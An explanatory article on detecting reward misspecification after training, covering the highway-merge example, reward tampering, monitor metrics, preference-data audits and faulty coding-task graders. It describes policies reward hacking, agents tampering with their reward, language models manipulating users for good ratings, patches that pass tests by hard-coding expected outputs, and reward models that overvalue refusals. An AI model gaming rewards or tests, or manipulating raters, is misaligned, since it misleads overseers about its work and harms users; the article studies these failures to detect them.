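# Checking for reward misspecification after the fact: decoupled human approval, trajectory anomaly detection and data audits

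## What goes wrong with a reward, and what a later check can see

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts and receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the program to get more reward. The rule the program uses to pick its actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. Each run of the policy produces a trajectory, a record of what the program observed and did and, for a language model, what it wrote. Engineers have used reinforcement learning for game players, robots and traffic control, and they also use it in the later stages of training language models. For language models, the reward comes either from a reward model (a second network trained on human preferences to score responses) or from a grader (a program or model that checks whether the language model completed its task).

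The true reward measures what designers actually want, but it is often hard to observe or unavailable, so they train on a proxy reward that they can compute. Reward misspecification is a gap between the proxy and the true reward that optimisation can exploit. Reward hacking occurs when optimisation exploits that gap, so that the policy gains proxy reward in a way that does not improve the true reward, or reduces it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a proxy as misspecified whenever it does not rank the possible outputs in the same order as the true reward.

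### A car that will not merge

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) gives an example that researchers still use. A traffic simulator fills a highway with cars that follow a standard model of human driving, in which each car goes as fast as it can and brakes when the car ahead is too close. A trained policy drives the cars that must merge from an on-ramp. It observes the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars just ahead and behind, and it sets the acceleration. The true reward favors a short average commute, while the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars.

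Policies with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Policies with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there, which can raise the proxy, average speed. As an invented example, suppose there are nineteen cars on the highway and one on the ramp. If the ramp car merges and everyone then drives at 20 metres per second, the average is 20. If it stays on the ramp, nineteen cars drive at 25 and one at zero, so the average is 23.75, almost a fifth higher, even though one driver never completes the trip.

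Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem a formal definition. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$: add up the rewards along a trajectory, discounting later ones, and average over the trajectories that the policy produces. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

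The highway example meets the definition if $\pi$ is the policy that merges and $\pi'$ is the policy that parks. Skalse and colleagues also proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Since almost any proxy can therefore be hacked in principle, it is more useful to ask whether hacking occurred in a particular training run.

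Answering that question requires a standard of comparison, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes one. It compares the trained policy with a base policy, some ordinary way of doing the task, and defines reward hacking as earning less true reward than the base policy does. Applying this test to a car doesn't require knowing what perfect driving looks like. In the paper's version of the merge, the true reward is negative total commute time, so scores nearer zero are better. The base policy, which imitated human driving, scored about −2,280. A policy trained on the true reward reached −930, and one trained on average speed fell to −57,380, about 25 times worse than the base policy.

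### Three ways to write the wrong reward

Pan and colleagues sorted their faulty proxies into three kinds, and traffic offers a version of each.

Misweighting means that the proxy includes the right goals but gives them the wrong relative weights. Suppose the city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, because hard acceleration burns fuel. If the reward counts both but gives acceleration too little weight, a policy can score well while causing more emissions than the city would accept.

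A proxy uses the wrong concept (Pan and colleagues call this an ontological misspecification) when it measures something else under the same name. For example, "congestion" could mean long commutes or low average speed. Substituting one for the other is the fault in the merge example, and it looks harmless because the two occur together on an ordinary day.

A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing, but over too small a region or too short a time. For example, a city may monitor speed only on highways because monitoring every road is too expensive, and the policy can then push queues into the side streets.

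The kind of fault in a reward does not determine how much damage it does. Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards across traffic, epidemic control, an Atari game and insulin dosing, and five led to a drop in true reward. Those five were one of the four proxies with wrong weights, three of the four that used the wrong concept, and the only one with the wrong scope. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, and the count also depends on how hard the proxy is optimised. For example, an Atari proxy that penalised jerky movement too little is counted as harmless, but with longer training on it, the true reward first rose along with the proxy and then fell.

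### Exploiting the reward and tampering with it

With the parked car, average speed really did rise, and the simulator recorded it correctly. If the car had instead altered the speed log, the engineer might have seen the same result on the screen. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls the first kind of failure reward gaming, where the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and the second reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. The agent can tamper with the human feedback used to train a reward model, the observations the model receives, its code, or the memory cell that holds the score.

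*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) makes the same distinction and gives a partly real example. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, so a capable enough agent could use it to set its own score.

The line between tampering and other kinds of reward hacking is not sharp. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking, and note that a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering whose effects show up in the state of the environment. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) studies a borderline case, in which language models learn to manipulate users into giving good ratings. The paper calls this "feedback gaming" because the models exploit a weakness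 in how users rate and do not change what users value. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes of surprising machine behaviour. They also separate gamed training signals from broken environment constraints, but concede that their categories overlap.

The distinction still matters to someone checking a run because it determines where to look. Tampering makes the feedback the agent received differ from the feedback the process should have issued, and a protected copy of the latter will expose the difference. Exploitation leaves every number in the log correct, so a checker can detect it only by comparing those numbers with something the reward never measured.

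### Why the reward curve looks healthy

Engineers follow training on a plot of reward against time, which shows the proxy rather than the true reward. When the larger policies stopped merging, average speed went up, so the curve rose as it would in a successful run. A flat curve can also accompany a failure. When Pan and colleagues allowed a traffic policy finer control over acceleration, the proxy stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell.

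Checking beforehand that the proxy correlates with the true reward does not rule out hacking. Pan and colleagues computed that correlation over 30 runs, for policies early and late in training, and found it clearly positive in most of their settings, including ones where hacking occurred. The merge was the exception, with a negative correlation. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation in their own version of the merge when they sampled human-like driving. These findings need not conflict, because the correlation depends on which driving is sampled, and human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on an on-ramp. Optimisation leads the policy into situations that the sample did not contain.

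Language models show the same pattern. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) plots two reasoning tasks on which training accuracy climbs steeply while accuracy on unseen test problems stagnates or wavers. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned small grid puzzles into text. Each puzzle has an observed reward for the agent and a hidden reward that measures what the designer intended. In a puzzle with a hazardous shortcut, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the observed reward and 13.4 on the hidden one. They then trained smaller open models directly on the observed reward, which rose while the hidden reward either fell or did not improve.

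Even the hidden reward can be misleading. In a puzzle about accepting interruption, one model earned close to the maximum hidden reward because it mistook the shutdown tile for an object to collect and walked onto it. Only reading the trajectory revealed this mistake.

### What each check inspects, and when

A check on the reward therefore needs information from outside the reward. The three available sources are the material people use to build the reward, human judgement of what the policy does, and records of the policy's behaviour.

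| Check | What it inspects | When | What it compares with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data audit | Preference data, tasks, graders, reward model | Before training | What ought to earn reward |
| Held-out approval | Human judgements of sampled behaviour | During and after training | The proxy reward for the same behaviour |
| Trajectory anomaly detection | Recorded runs | During training, before release and in use | A trusted policy, or an account of acceptable conduct |

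In the highway example, an auditor would read the reward formula and ask how average speed could rise without anyone arriving sooner. A person giving approval would watch clips of the merge and object to the parked car, regardless of its score. An anomaly detector would compare the car's accelerations with those of a trusted policy, which people have verified as acceptable. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this comparison, partly because the car's behavior switches abruptly from merging to parking as networks grow.

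A check becomes less useful once the policy trains against it. Wang and colleagues point out that if engineers use a metric they monitor during training to decide when to stop, or add it to the training objective, the metric is also being optimised and can fail just as the reward did. An audit finished before training avoids this problem, and so does inspecting a frozen policy, as long as nobody feeds the results back into training.

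Decoupled approval is a training rule, not a monitor, although it often appears in lists of such checks. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced it. At every step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent carries out one, and a supervisor judges the other, called the query action. Only the supervisor's approval of the query action changes the policy. If the action carried out corrupts the feedback, the corruption does not systematically favour that action, so the policy has less incentive to tamper. The method produces no suspicion score or flag. It also assumes that the supervisor's approval is accurate, so a supervisor who judged actions by their effect on average speed would still teach the car to park.

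Independence does provide a check, though, when it separates human judgement from training, rather than the judged action from the action taken, as in decoupled approval. In held-out approval, people rate a sample of behaviour, and their ratings are never used as reward. If the ratings fall while the proxy rises, the proxy has diverged from human approval. Because the optimiser never received the ratings, it had no direct pressure to inflate them. Uesato and colleagues mention a related 2017 proposal by Armstrong and O'Rourke for question-answering systems, in which no output that a human supervisor sees is ever used as training feedback.

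### Measuring how well a detector works

A monitor is any person, statistic or model that inspects trajectories and returns a suspicion score or a flag. Judging a monitor requires four quantities. To illustrate them, suppose a monitor scores ten runs. In four of them the car parks on the ramp, and the scores are 95, 80, 60 and 30. In the other six the car drives acceptably, and the scores are 70, 50, 40, 25, 15 and 5. The monitor's operator picks a threshold and flags every run that scores above it.

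The true-positive rate is the share of bad runs that the monitor flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable runs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are bad.

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 6 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |
| 45 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| 28 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |

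Lowering the threshold catches more parked cars but also flags more acceptable runs. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random bad run gets a higher score than a random acceptable one. Four bad and six acceptable runs make 24 pairs. The bad runs with scores of 95 and 80 each outscore all six acceptable runs, the one with 60 outscores five, and the one with 30 outscores three. The bad run therefore scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. With so few runs, a single pair changes the AUROC by about 0.04, so small differences between detectors on small test sets mean little.

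Precision depends heavily on how common bad runs are, while AUROC and the two rates do not. If the threshold stays at 45 and the monitor performs just as well on 2,000 runs of which 20 are bad, it flags 15 of the bad runs and 660 of the acceptable ones, and precision drops from 60% to about 2%.

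## Auditing preference data and the reward model before training

Preference data consist of pairs. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and the dataset stores a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model learns scores that reproduce these choices. Most reward models assume that the gap between two scores sets the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

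$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88.

Nothing in the formula records why the person chose as they did. If people often picked the response with the warmer tone, the reward model learns to score warmth, and a policy can later collect that score whether or not its answers help anyone. An audit at this stage looks for such features before there is a policy to exploit them. (Where a grader issues the reward, the faults lie in its tests and need an audit of their own.)

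### Measuring which features a reward model scores highly

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for this and tests it on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs of responses that people compared for helpfulness and harmlessness. The procedure also needs two reward models, one from before training on the dataset and one from after. The study used two small models from the open-source project OpenAssistant. OpenAssistant had trained the first on three older datasets and the second on those three plus HH-RLHF.

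The auditor first lists two kinds of features. Target features are the qualities the designers want to reward, here helpfulness and harmlessness. Spoiler features are qualities that might earn reward by accident, and Revel and colleagues listed 17 of them, including eloquence, positive tone, refusal and talking as if human. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then labelled all 321,600 responses for every feature. Most labels were yes or no, because the model had used a scale from 1 to 3 inconsistently in early trials.

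The next step is a regression of the reward model's scores on these labels:

$$r(t_i^*) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i^*(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $t_i^*$ is either response in pair $i$ together with its prompt, and $t_i^*(\tau)$ is 1 if the response has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't. The fixed effect $\alpha_i$ is a separate constant for each prompt, which absorbs whatever makes all answers to that prompt score high or low. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, which Revel and colleagues call the feature imprint, is how many points the score rises when a response has the feature and the prompt and all other labels stay the same.

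Since each prompt has exactly two responses, subtracting one equation from the other removes $\alpha_i$:

$$r(t_i^c) - r(t_i^r) = \sum_\tau \beta_\tau \big(t_i^c(\tau) - t_i^r(\tau)\big) + \text{noise}$$

with $c$ for chosen and $r$ for rejected. A pair therefore carries information about harmlessness only if one response is harmless and the other is not. That is a minority of HH-RLHF, where GPT-4 Turbo called 94% of the chosen responses harmless and 90% of the rejected ones.

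Some of the coefficients before and after training on HH-RLHF:

| Feature of the response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| More positive in tone (per step) | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| A refusal | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |
| Coherent | 0.23 | −0.38 |

Scores on the later model range from −8.5 to 6.2, so 2.09 points is about a seventh of the range. If a harmless but plain answer and a harmful but eloquent one match on every other label, the coefficients imply that the earlier model scores the harmful answer about 2.2 points higher, while the later model scores the harmless one about 1.3 points higher. This suggests that the dataset did much of what its makers wanted.

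The rest of the table is less reassuring. A neutral, unhelpful answer would gain 1.08 points by becoming helpful, but 1.58 by becoming eloquent and cheerful instead. A policy trained on this reward could learn to be eloquent and cheerful rather than helpful, much as the car in the merge example learned to stay on the ramp because that raised average speed. Refusing also earns 0.61 points on top of whatever the response earns for being harmless, which could teach a policy to refuse too often. The negative coefficient on coherence is odd enough that an auditor should read some of the pairs behind it.

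These are associations, and they depend on which features were labelled. Length was not labelled, so if the reward model favours longer answers, the effect would show up under eloquence or some other label. The associations also depend on the labeller. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller models relabel 1% of the data, agreement with GPT-4 Turbo was high on harmlessness and coherence and lower on helpfulness, while some of the labels for tone and eloquence were entirely uncorrelated. The fall from 1.40 to 0.81 therefore applies only to eloquence as GPT-4 Turbo labelled it.

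### Comparing the model before and after, then rewriting

A simpler measure is how often the reward model gives the chosen response the higher score. The share was 57% before training on HH-RLHF and 74% after, and on 48% of pairs both models agreed with the human. Those three numbers fix the whole table:

| | Agrees after | Disagrees after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed before | 48% | 9% | 57% |
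| Disagreed before | 26% | 17% | 43% |
| Total | 74% | 26% | 100% |

Revel and colleagues report 8% and 18% in the "Disagrees after" column, where the table has 9% and 17%, because of rounding. The gain of 17 points is a net figure. Training on the data brought the model into agreement with the human on about a quarter of the pairs, but made it disagree on another 8%, nearly 13,000 pairs, where it had previously agreed.

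The total of the "Disagrees after" column, 26%, is what Revel and colleagues call "alignment resistance", the share of pairs on which the trained reward model still scores the rejected response higher. Their abstract ties this figure to the parts of the dataset where the labelling model, GPT-4 Turbo, disagreed with the humans. The body of the paper correctly computes it over all pairs, as the definition requires, and the remaining 74% are the pairs on which the reward model agrees with the human. Among the pairs where GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the human, the paper's breakdown by group implies a much higher failure rate of roughly 54%, assuming that GPT-4 Turbo was equally likely to have a preference in each of the four cells.

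The last step tests directly whether style alone can change the reward model's score. Revel and colleagues drew a random 1% of the pairs, about 1,600, and had another language model, Mistral 7B, change the vocabulary and grammar while keeping the meaning. They checked how similar the old and new texts were, labelled the new versions, and analysed those whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels had not changed. The reward model's agreement with the human choice fell from 74% to 71%. Of the stylistic features, only tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds of a new disagreement rose by roughly a tenth when the chosen response became less positive or the rejected one more positive. This effect is small, but the rewrite was mild, and an optimiser would push tone much further.

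The procedure shows what a reward model scores highly. The study did not train a policy, so it did not test whether acting on the findings gives a better one.

### What a disagreement can mean

GPT-4 Turbo's labels give reason to doubt that the 26% is the reward model's error rate. Revel and colleagues derived a preference for each pair from which response GPT-4 Turbo had marked as more helpful or more harmless. This preference matched the human choice on 86% of the pairs where the reward model agreed with the human both before and after training, but on only 34% of those where it disagreed both times. On about two thirds of that second group, GPT-4 Turbo's preference matched the reward model's instead.

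The 86% and the 34% can only describe 27% of the data, around 43,000 pairs, because GPT-4 Turbo marked both responses alike on the other 73%. Revel and colleagues read some of those other pairs and confirmed that in many the two responses are nearly interchangeable. A reward model that ranks such a pair opposite to its label may have done little more than choose differently between two nearly equal responses.

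A real difference has at least three possible explanations. The reward model may be wrong, for instance because it scored a cheerful tone above a correct answer. The human label may be wrong, through haste or a slip. Or the human may be right and both models wrong, because they learned the same habits from similar text. Revel and colleagues suspect some overlap of this kind, but could not test for it because they had no access to the models' original training data. Agreement between two language models is weak evidence against a human if both would make the same mistake.

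The paper is also inconsistent about how it converts labels into preferences. When one response is helpful but harmful and the other is harmless but unhelpful, the helpful one is preferred in the decision table, but a footnote describes the opposite. Under the table's rule, a human who correctly chose a refusal over useful instructions for a crime counts as disagreeing with the labeller. Anyone repeating the method should settle this rule first, because such pairs matter most in safety data.

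An auditor should therefore not change labels in bulk wherever they differ from the reward model's ranking. The disagreements identify which pairs a person needs to review.

### Finding labels that contradict their neighbours

Reading all 42,000 disagreements would take a long time. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to shorten the list, using the same 160,800 pairs. It proposes judging each record alongside records with similar prompts, on the grounds that a wrong label often contradicts theirs.

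The name refers to the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit among players by averaging what each one adds to all the groups they could join. If the players are training records, computing it exactly would require retraining a model on an impractically large number of subsets. Song and colleagues keep only the simplest term, the effect of one record on another, and measure it without training by placing one record in the prompt as an example.

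For each record, an embedding model finds the 15 records with the most similar prompts. A language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then sees the record's conversation with both responses in random order, and the auditor notes the probability it gives to the response the human chose. The auditor repeats this 15 times, each time with one neighbour and its label shown first. The influence of neighbour $j$ on record $i$ is the change in log-probability:

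$$\Delta LL_{i,j} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x$ is a conversation with its two responses and $y$ is the human's choice. As an invented case, if the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.6 on its own and 0.3 after seeing a neighbour, the influence is $\log(0.3/0.6) \approx -0.69$. The neighbour's label makes this one look wrong.

The method averages over the 15 neighbours to get the record's raw score, then subtracts the mean of the neighbours' own scores and divides by their standard deviation. Very low and very high scores are both suspicious. A very low score means that the label looked ordinary until the method took the neighbours into account. A very high score usually means that the label was implausible from the start and became only partly plausible given the neighbours.

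In one example from the dataset's test portion, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether he can drive. One response suggests that he try driving and see how it goes, and the other advises against it and offers to call a car. The human label favours the first response. In the neighbour that contradicts this label most strongly, a user wants help cheating his way out of a drink-driving charge, and the label favours a refusal.

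In the training portion Song and colleagues flagged the 8,500 most extreme records, 5.3% of the total. They paired each with its most contradictory neighbour and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, whether either label was objectively wrong. The counts in the paper describe records in some places and pairs in others, and they fit together like this:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
| Records flagged, each paired with one neighbour | 8,500 |
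| Pairs that received a verdict (a safety filter blocked 15) | 8,485 |
| Pairs judged consistent | 4,969 |
| Pairs judged contradictory | 3,516 (41%) |
| of which one label is wrong | 3,016 |
| of which both labels are wrong | 500 |
| Wrong labels, counted pair by pair (3,016 + 2 × 500) | 4,016 |
| Distinct wrong records | 3,873 |

The last two rows differ by 143 because several flagged records can share a neighbour. In 2,750 of the contradictory pairs, Gemini marked the flagged record's label as faulty, either alone or along with its neighbour's. By this standard, 32% of flagged records had a faulty label, compared with 15% in a random sample.

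If the 15% rate holds across the dataset, about 24,000 labels are faulty and the audit found fewer than 4,000 of them. The score ranks all records with an AUROC of 0.657, which is better than chance but far from separating faulty labels cleanly from sound ones. It suits an auditor who can check a few thousand pairs and wants to find more errors than a random sample would contain. If the 15% estimate is right, faulty labels can explain only part of the SEAL result. Even if all 24,000 were among the 42,000 pairs on which that reward model disagreed with the human, about 18,000 disagreements would need another cause.

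These results depend on Gemini's judgement. Song and colleagues checked it on the test portion, where they flagged 450 pairs and Gemini confirmed 191 errors, by giving the same pairs to Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8. Any two of the three models agreed on 60% to 68% of pairs. Gemini found contradictions in 38% of pairs and the other two in 35% and 25%, so at those rates any two would agree by chance on 53% to 57%. All three agreed on only 38 errors. Reading a few examples is enough to see that HH-RLHF contains bad labels, but the number found varies greatly with the judge.

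The Shapley part of the method also contributed less than the title suggests. In HH-RLHF, the useful signal for finding faulty labels was how a record's neighbours affect it. The record's Shapley-style value, which measures how much it helps its neighbours, identified faulty labels no better than random sampling.

That second score did work on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people graded single responses from 0 to 4. Song and colleagues looked for top-graded responses that made the model worse at predicting other top-graded responses, and matched them with similar responses graded 0 or 1. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of 70 pairs, compared with 4 of 70 in a control sample. In one contradictory pair, a rater gave full marks to a list of apparently invented academic papers, while another rater gave 1 out of 4 to an answer with equally unsupported studies. A reward model trained on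 labels like the first rater's learns to give plausible citations high scores.

Comparing labels with their neighbours finds those that differ from the local pattern, but it can't detect a fault in the pattern itself, which matters for reward hacking. If nearly all raters favour confident answers over correct ones, their labels are consistent with each other and the method flags the careful rater's labels as anomalies.

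### Whether cleaning the labels improved the policy

Unlike the other audits here, Song and colleagues retrained a model on the cleaned data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The change in a response's probability under the policy since training started acts as an implicit reward. Reward accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward.

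| Training data | All 8,535 test pairs | 142 test pairs with labels reversed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Uncleaned | 68.45% | 69.01% |
| Confirmed errors deleted | 68.76% | 71.83% |
| Reversed labels flipped, pairs with two bad responses deleted | 68.96% | 70.42% |
| All flagged records deleted, no judge | 68.79% | 72.54% |

(The right-hand column scores the model against the corrected labels. None of the cleaned versions deleted prompts with almost no close neighbours, because a rare topic can look like a contradiction.)

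The best overall gain is half a percentage point, or about 44 test pairs, and the best gain in the right-hand column is five pairs. A second run on the flipped data, with an earlier version of the training software, reached only 68.55% overall. To check whether the gain was due to chance, Song and colleagues repeated the last fifth of training five times on flipped and on uncleaned data. Training on the flipped data scored 3.6 points higher on the 142 pairs in a consistent pattern ($p = 0.008$), but only 0.15 points higher on the whole test set with its labels corrected. The benefit looks real but small. The judge also seems to add little to it, since deleting everything the score flagged worked about as well as paying for 8,500 verdicts.

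There is better evidence that the confirmed errors conflict with the rest of the data. After training on everything, the model agreed with the labels on 71% of clean training pairs but only 41% of the confirmed errors, so more often than not it ranked the mislabelled pairs opposite to the labels it had trained on. The same would happen to correct labels in a dataset where most similar labels were wrong.

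Reward accuracy measures how a policy ranks existing responses. Song and colleagues didn't have anyone compare what the retrained policies write, so they haven't shown that the policies' behaviour improved.

### Keeping a record of why each label was given

HH-RLHF stores only the choices, not the reasons for them, so both audits rely on guesses about the reasons. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) built a labelling procedure for safety data that records the reasons during labelling.

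The language model Llama-3.3-70B first records each prompt's topic and five yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the user asks for actionable steps. For each response, it records four more attributes, including whether the response is a refusal and whether it contains substantive information. Eight written rules then use these records to assign each response a verdict. On a harmless topic, for example, a refusal is an "unjustified refusal". On a sensitive topic where the user wants a method or steps, a refusal is a "justified refusal" and a substantive answer is "harmful compliance". The verdicts have a fixed ranking, from best to worst: helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. The response with the higher-ranked verdict is labeled as chosen. The pair gets no label if the verdicts tie or if no rule covers the case.

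Anyone can then recompute a label from the stored form without calling the language model again. A reader who disagrees with a label can identify whether the form, the rule or the ranking is wrong. In one recorded pair, a user asks for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by lawyers. The procedure prefers the response that discusses them over the one that declines.

Lyu and Rahmani used an automated solver to prove that no two rules with different verdicts can apply to the same form. They also checked all 5,120 possible forms and found that 476 have no applicable rule. When they recomputed the 465 labels in their training set, all of them matched.

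The form can still be wrong. In a check of 200 prompts, Llama found requests for actionable steps in 43 where the majority of six human raters saw none, and it missed none that the majority found. This kind of error can cause a reasonable question on a sensitive topic to be classified as dangerous, and the rules then reward refusing it. For eight prompts, Llama wrote a refusal or a supportive message instead of filling in the form. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so Llama failed on more than a third of that group despite an overall success rate of 96%. The raters did not check the response attributes. The rules are also coarse. When a user wants a method on a sensitive topic, the rules count a safe and informative alternative as harmful compliance unless the form marks it as a refusal.

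Lyu and Rahmani trained a policy on the 465 pairs, with five random seeds. It refused 41% of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 85% of toxic prompts. They then compared these labels with labels from the same Llama model asked directly for a verdict, on 443 pairs that both could label. The recorded procedure led to 5.1 percentage points fewer refusals of harmless prompts and no detectable difference on toxic ones. The first result favours the procedure, but the procedure had itself selected the pairs, and about 70% of the answers to harmless prompts hit the length limit, so the quality of the extra answers is unknown. The paper claims no improvement in the policy. An auditor can use the records to see where to look when a label seems wrong, but Lyu and Rahmani have not yet tested whether human auditors find more errors with them.

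### Labels that shift with the rater's condition

Comparing neighbours would miss a bias that most raters share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an audit for one possible source of such bias. People who label data for long hours, some of it about abuse or suicide, may judge differently as strain builds up. The paper suggests that they come to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation.

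More labels would not remove such a shift. Let $p_0$ be the probability that an unaffected rater prefers response $y$, $f$ the share of labels given under strain, and $\delta$ the change in that probability under strain. The dataset then records

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

however large it is. With a fifth of labels affected and a change of 15 points, an even choice becomes 53 to 47. Fitting the reward model to that ratio puts $y$ ahead by $\log(0.53/0.47) \approx 0.12$ points.

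Training the policy can magnify the 0.12 lead in reward. The usual objective weighs reward against a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for moving away from the starting policy. At its optimum, the odds of $y$ over the alternative grow by a factor of $e^{0.12/\lambda}$, or about 3.3 for an illustrative $\lambda = 0.1$. The calculation rests on ideal assumptions, but it shows why a three-point bias in the labels is worth auditing for.

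Strain shared among raters also makes a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. No one has measured that correlation for preference data.

The audit checks whether strain on raters affects their labels. If it does, their preferences should drift over a working session, and drift more on distressing topics or after a run of sensitive prompts. Raters who share a vendor and a schedule should drift in similar ways. An auditor would first account for changes in topic, in the model that wrote the responses and in the instructions to raters. If the drift then vanishes, the hypothesis loses support. The test needs a timestamp on every label and an identifier for every rater. Public datasets often lack the identifiers, so a team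 that wants to run this audit has to plan for it when collecting the data.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report no results. Their evidence that labelling work causes distress comes mainly from content moderation, and they say direct evidence for preference ranking is limited. They plan a pilot study to test whether validation and comfort can be measured reliably in the answers of three successive versions of one open model, Tülu 3 8B, to 200 prompts. The pilot could not show that tired or distressed people caused any validation or comfort it found, because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons in that model's DPO data.

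## Auditing tasks and graders

When the reward comes from a grader, the data to audit are the tasks and the programs that score them, rather than preference pairs. Coding tasks are the best-studied case, and many follow the format of SWE-bench, a benchmark made from resolved bug reports in open-source projects. The model receives an instruction, usually the text of the report, and the code from before the fix. It writes a patch (a set of changes to the code), and the grader runs hidden tests on the patched code. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the others check that nothing else broke. The project's own fix serves as the reference patch. Training environments use the same format and turn the test result into the reward.

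*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a valid task as one where every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. To check this, an auditor chooses tasks, has experts compare each instruction with its tests, runs solutions known to be wrong, and examines what the agent can read or change. The auditor then repairs or removes the faulty tasks.

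### Two opposite errors

A grader can reject correct work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task to make a diagram tool show Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the instruction never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

A grader can also accept wrong work. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, describes a patch that passed its tests by always returning the one value the test expected, whatever the input.

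In training, the second error rewards bad work directly. The first error withholds reward from good work, so the policy can earn reward only by guessing or remembering the unstated detail, or by getting past the test some other way.

Both errors are common in training data. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) audits 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, a public training set, and requires every suspected error to be reproducible by running code. To show that a test was too strict, a language model had to write an alternative fix that the test rejected. The audit found overly strict tests in 1,091 tasks (48%), although language models also judged whether the alternative fixes were correct.

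Rajan looked for the opposite error, wrong patches that pass their tests, in runs that the makers of a coding model had selected for its training because the patches passed. He executed 873 patches that differed from the reference fix. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% of them gave a different answer from the reference. A language model reviewed these differences and judged 60 of the 873 patches (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. Most of the others differed harmlessly, such as in output order. No person checked the model's verdicts.

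*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), proves that a monitor cannot detect this second error from the training record alone. The record looks the same whether all the accepted answers are correct or some are wrong, so the monitor raises the alarm equally often in both cases.

### Choosing the tasks: OpenAI's two audits

Auditing a random sample of tasks gives an estimate of how common faults are. To find faults quickly, an auditor can instead pick tasks that capable models keep failing, or ones that they pass when they shouldn't be able to. The resulting fault rate applies only to the tasks picked.

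OpenAI's first audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had selected the 500 in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. The audited tasks were those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of the faulty tasks the tests required a particular implementation, in 26 they checked behaviour that the instruction did not specify, and seven had other problems.

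OpenAI selected tasks that a model had failed, and a test that rejects correct work makes models fail, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16%) are faulty, and the audit gives no estimate for the other 362. The selection also makes it harder to find graders that accept wrong work, because o3 would tend to pass their tasks every time, and reviewers would then never see them.

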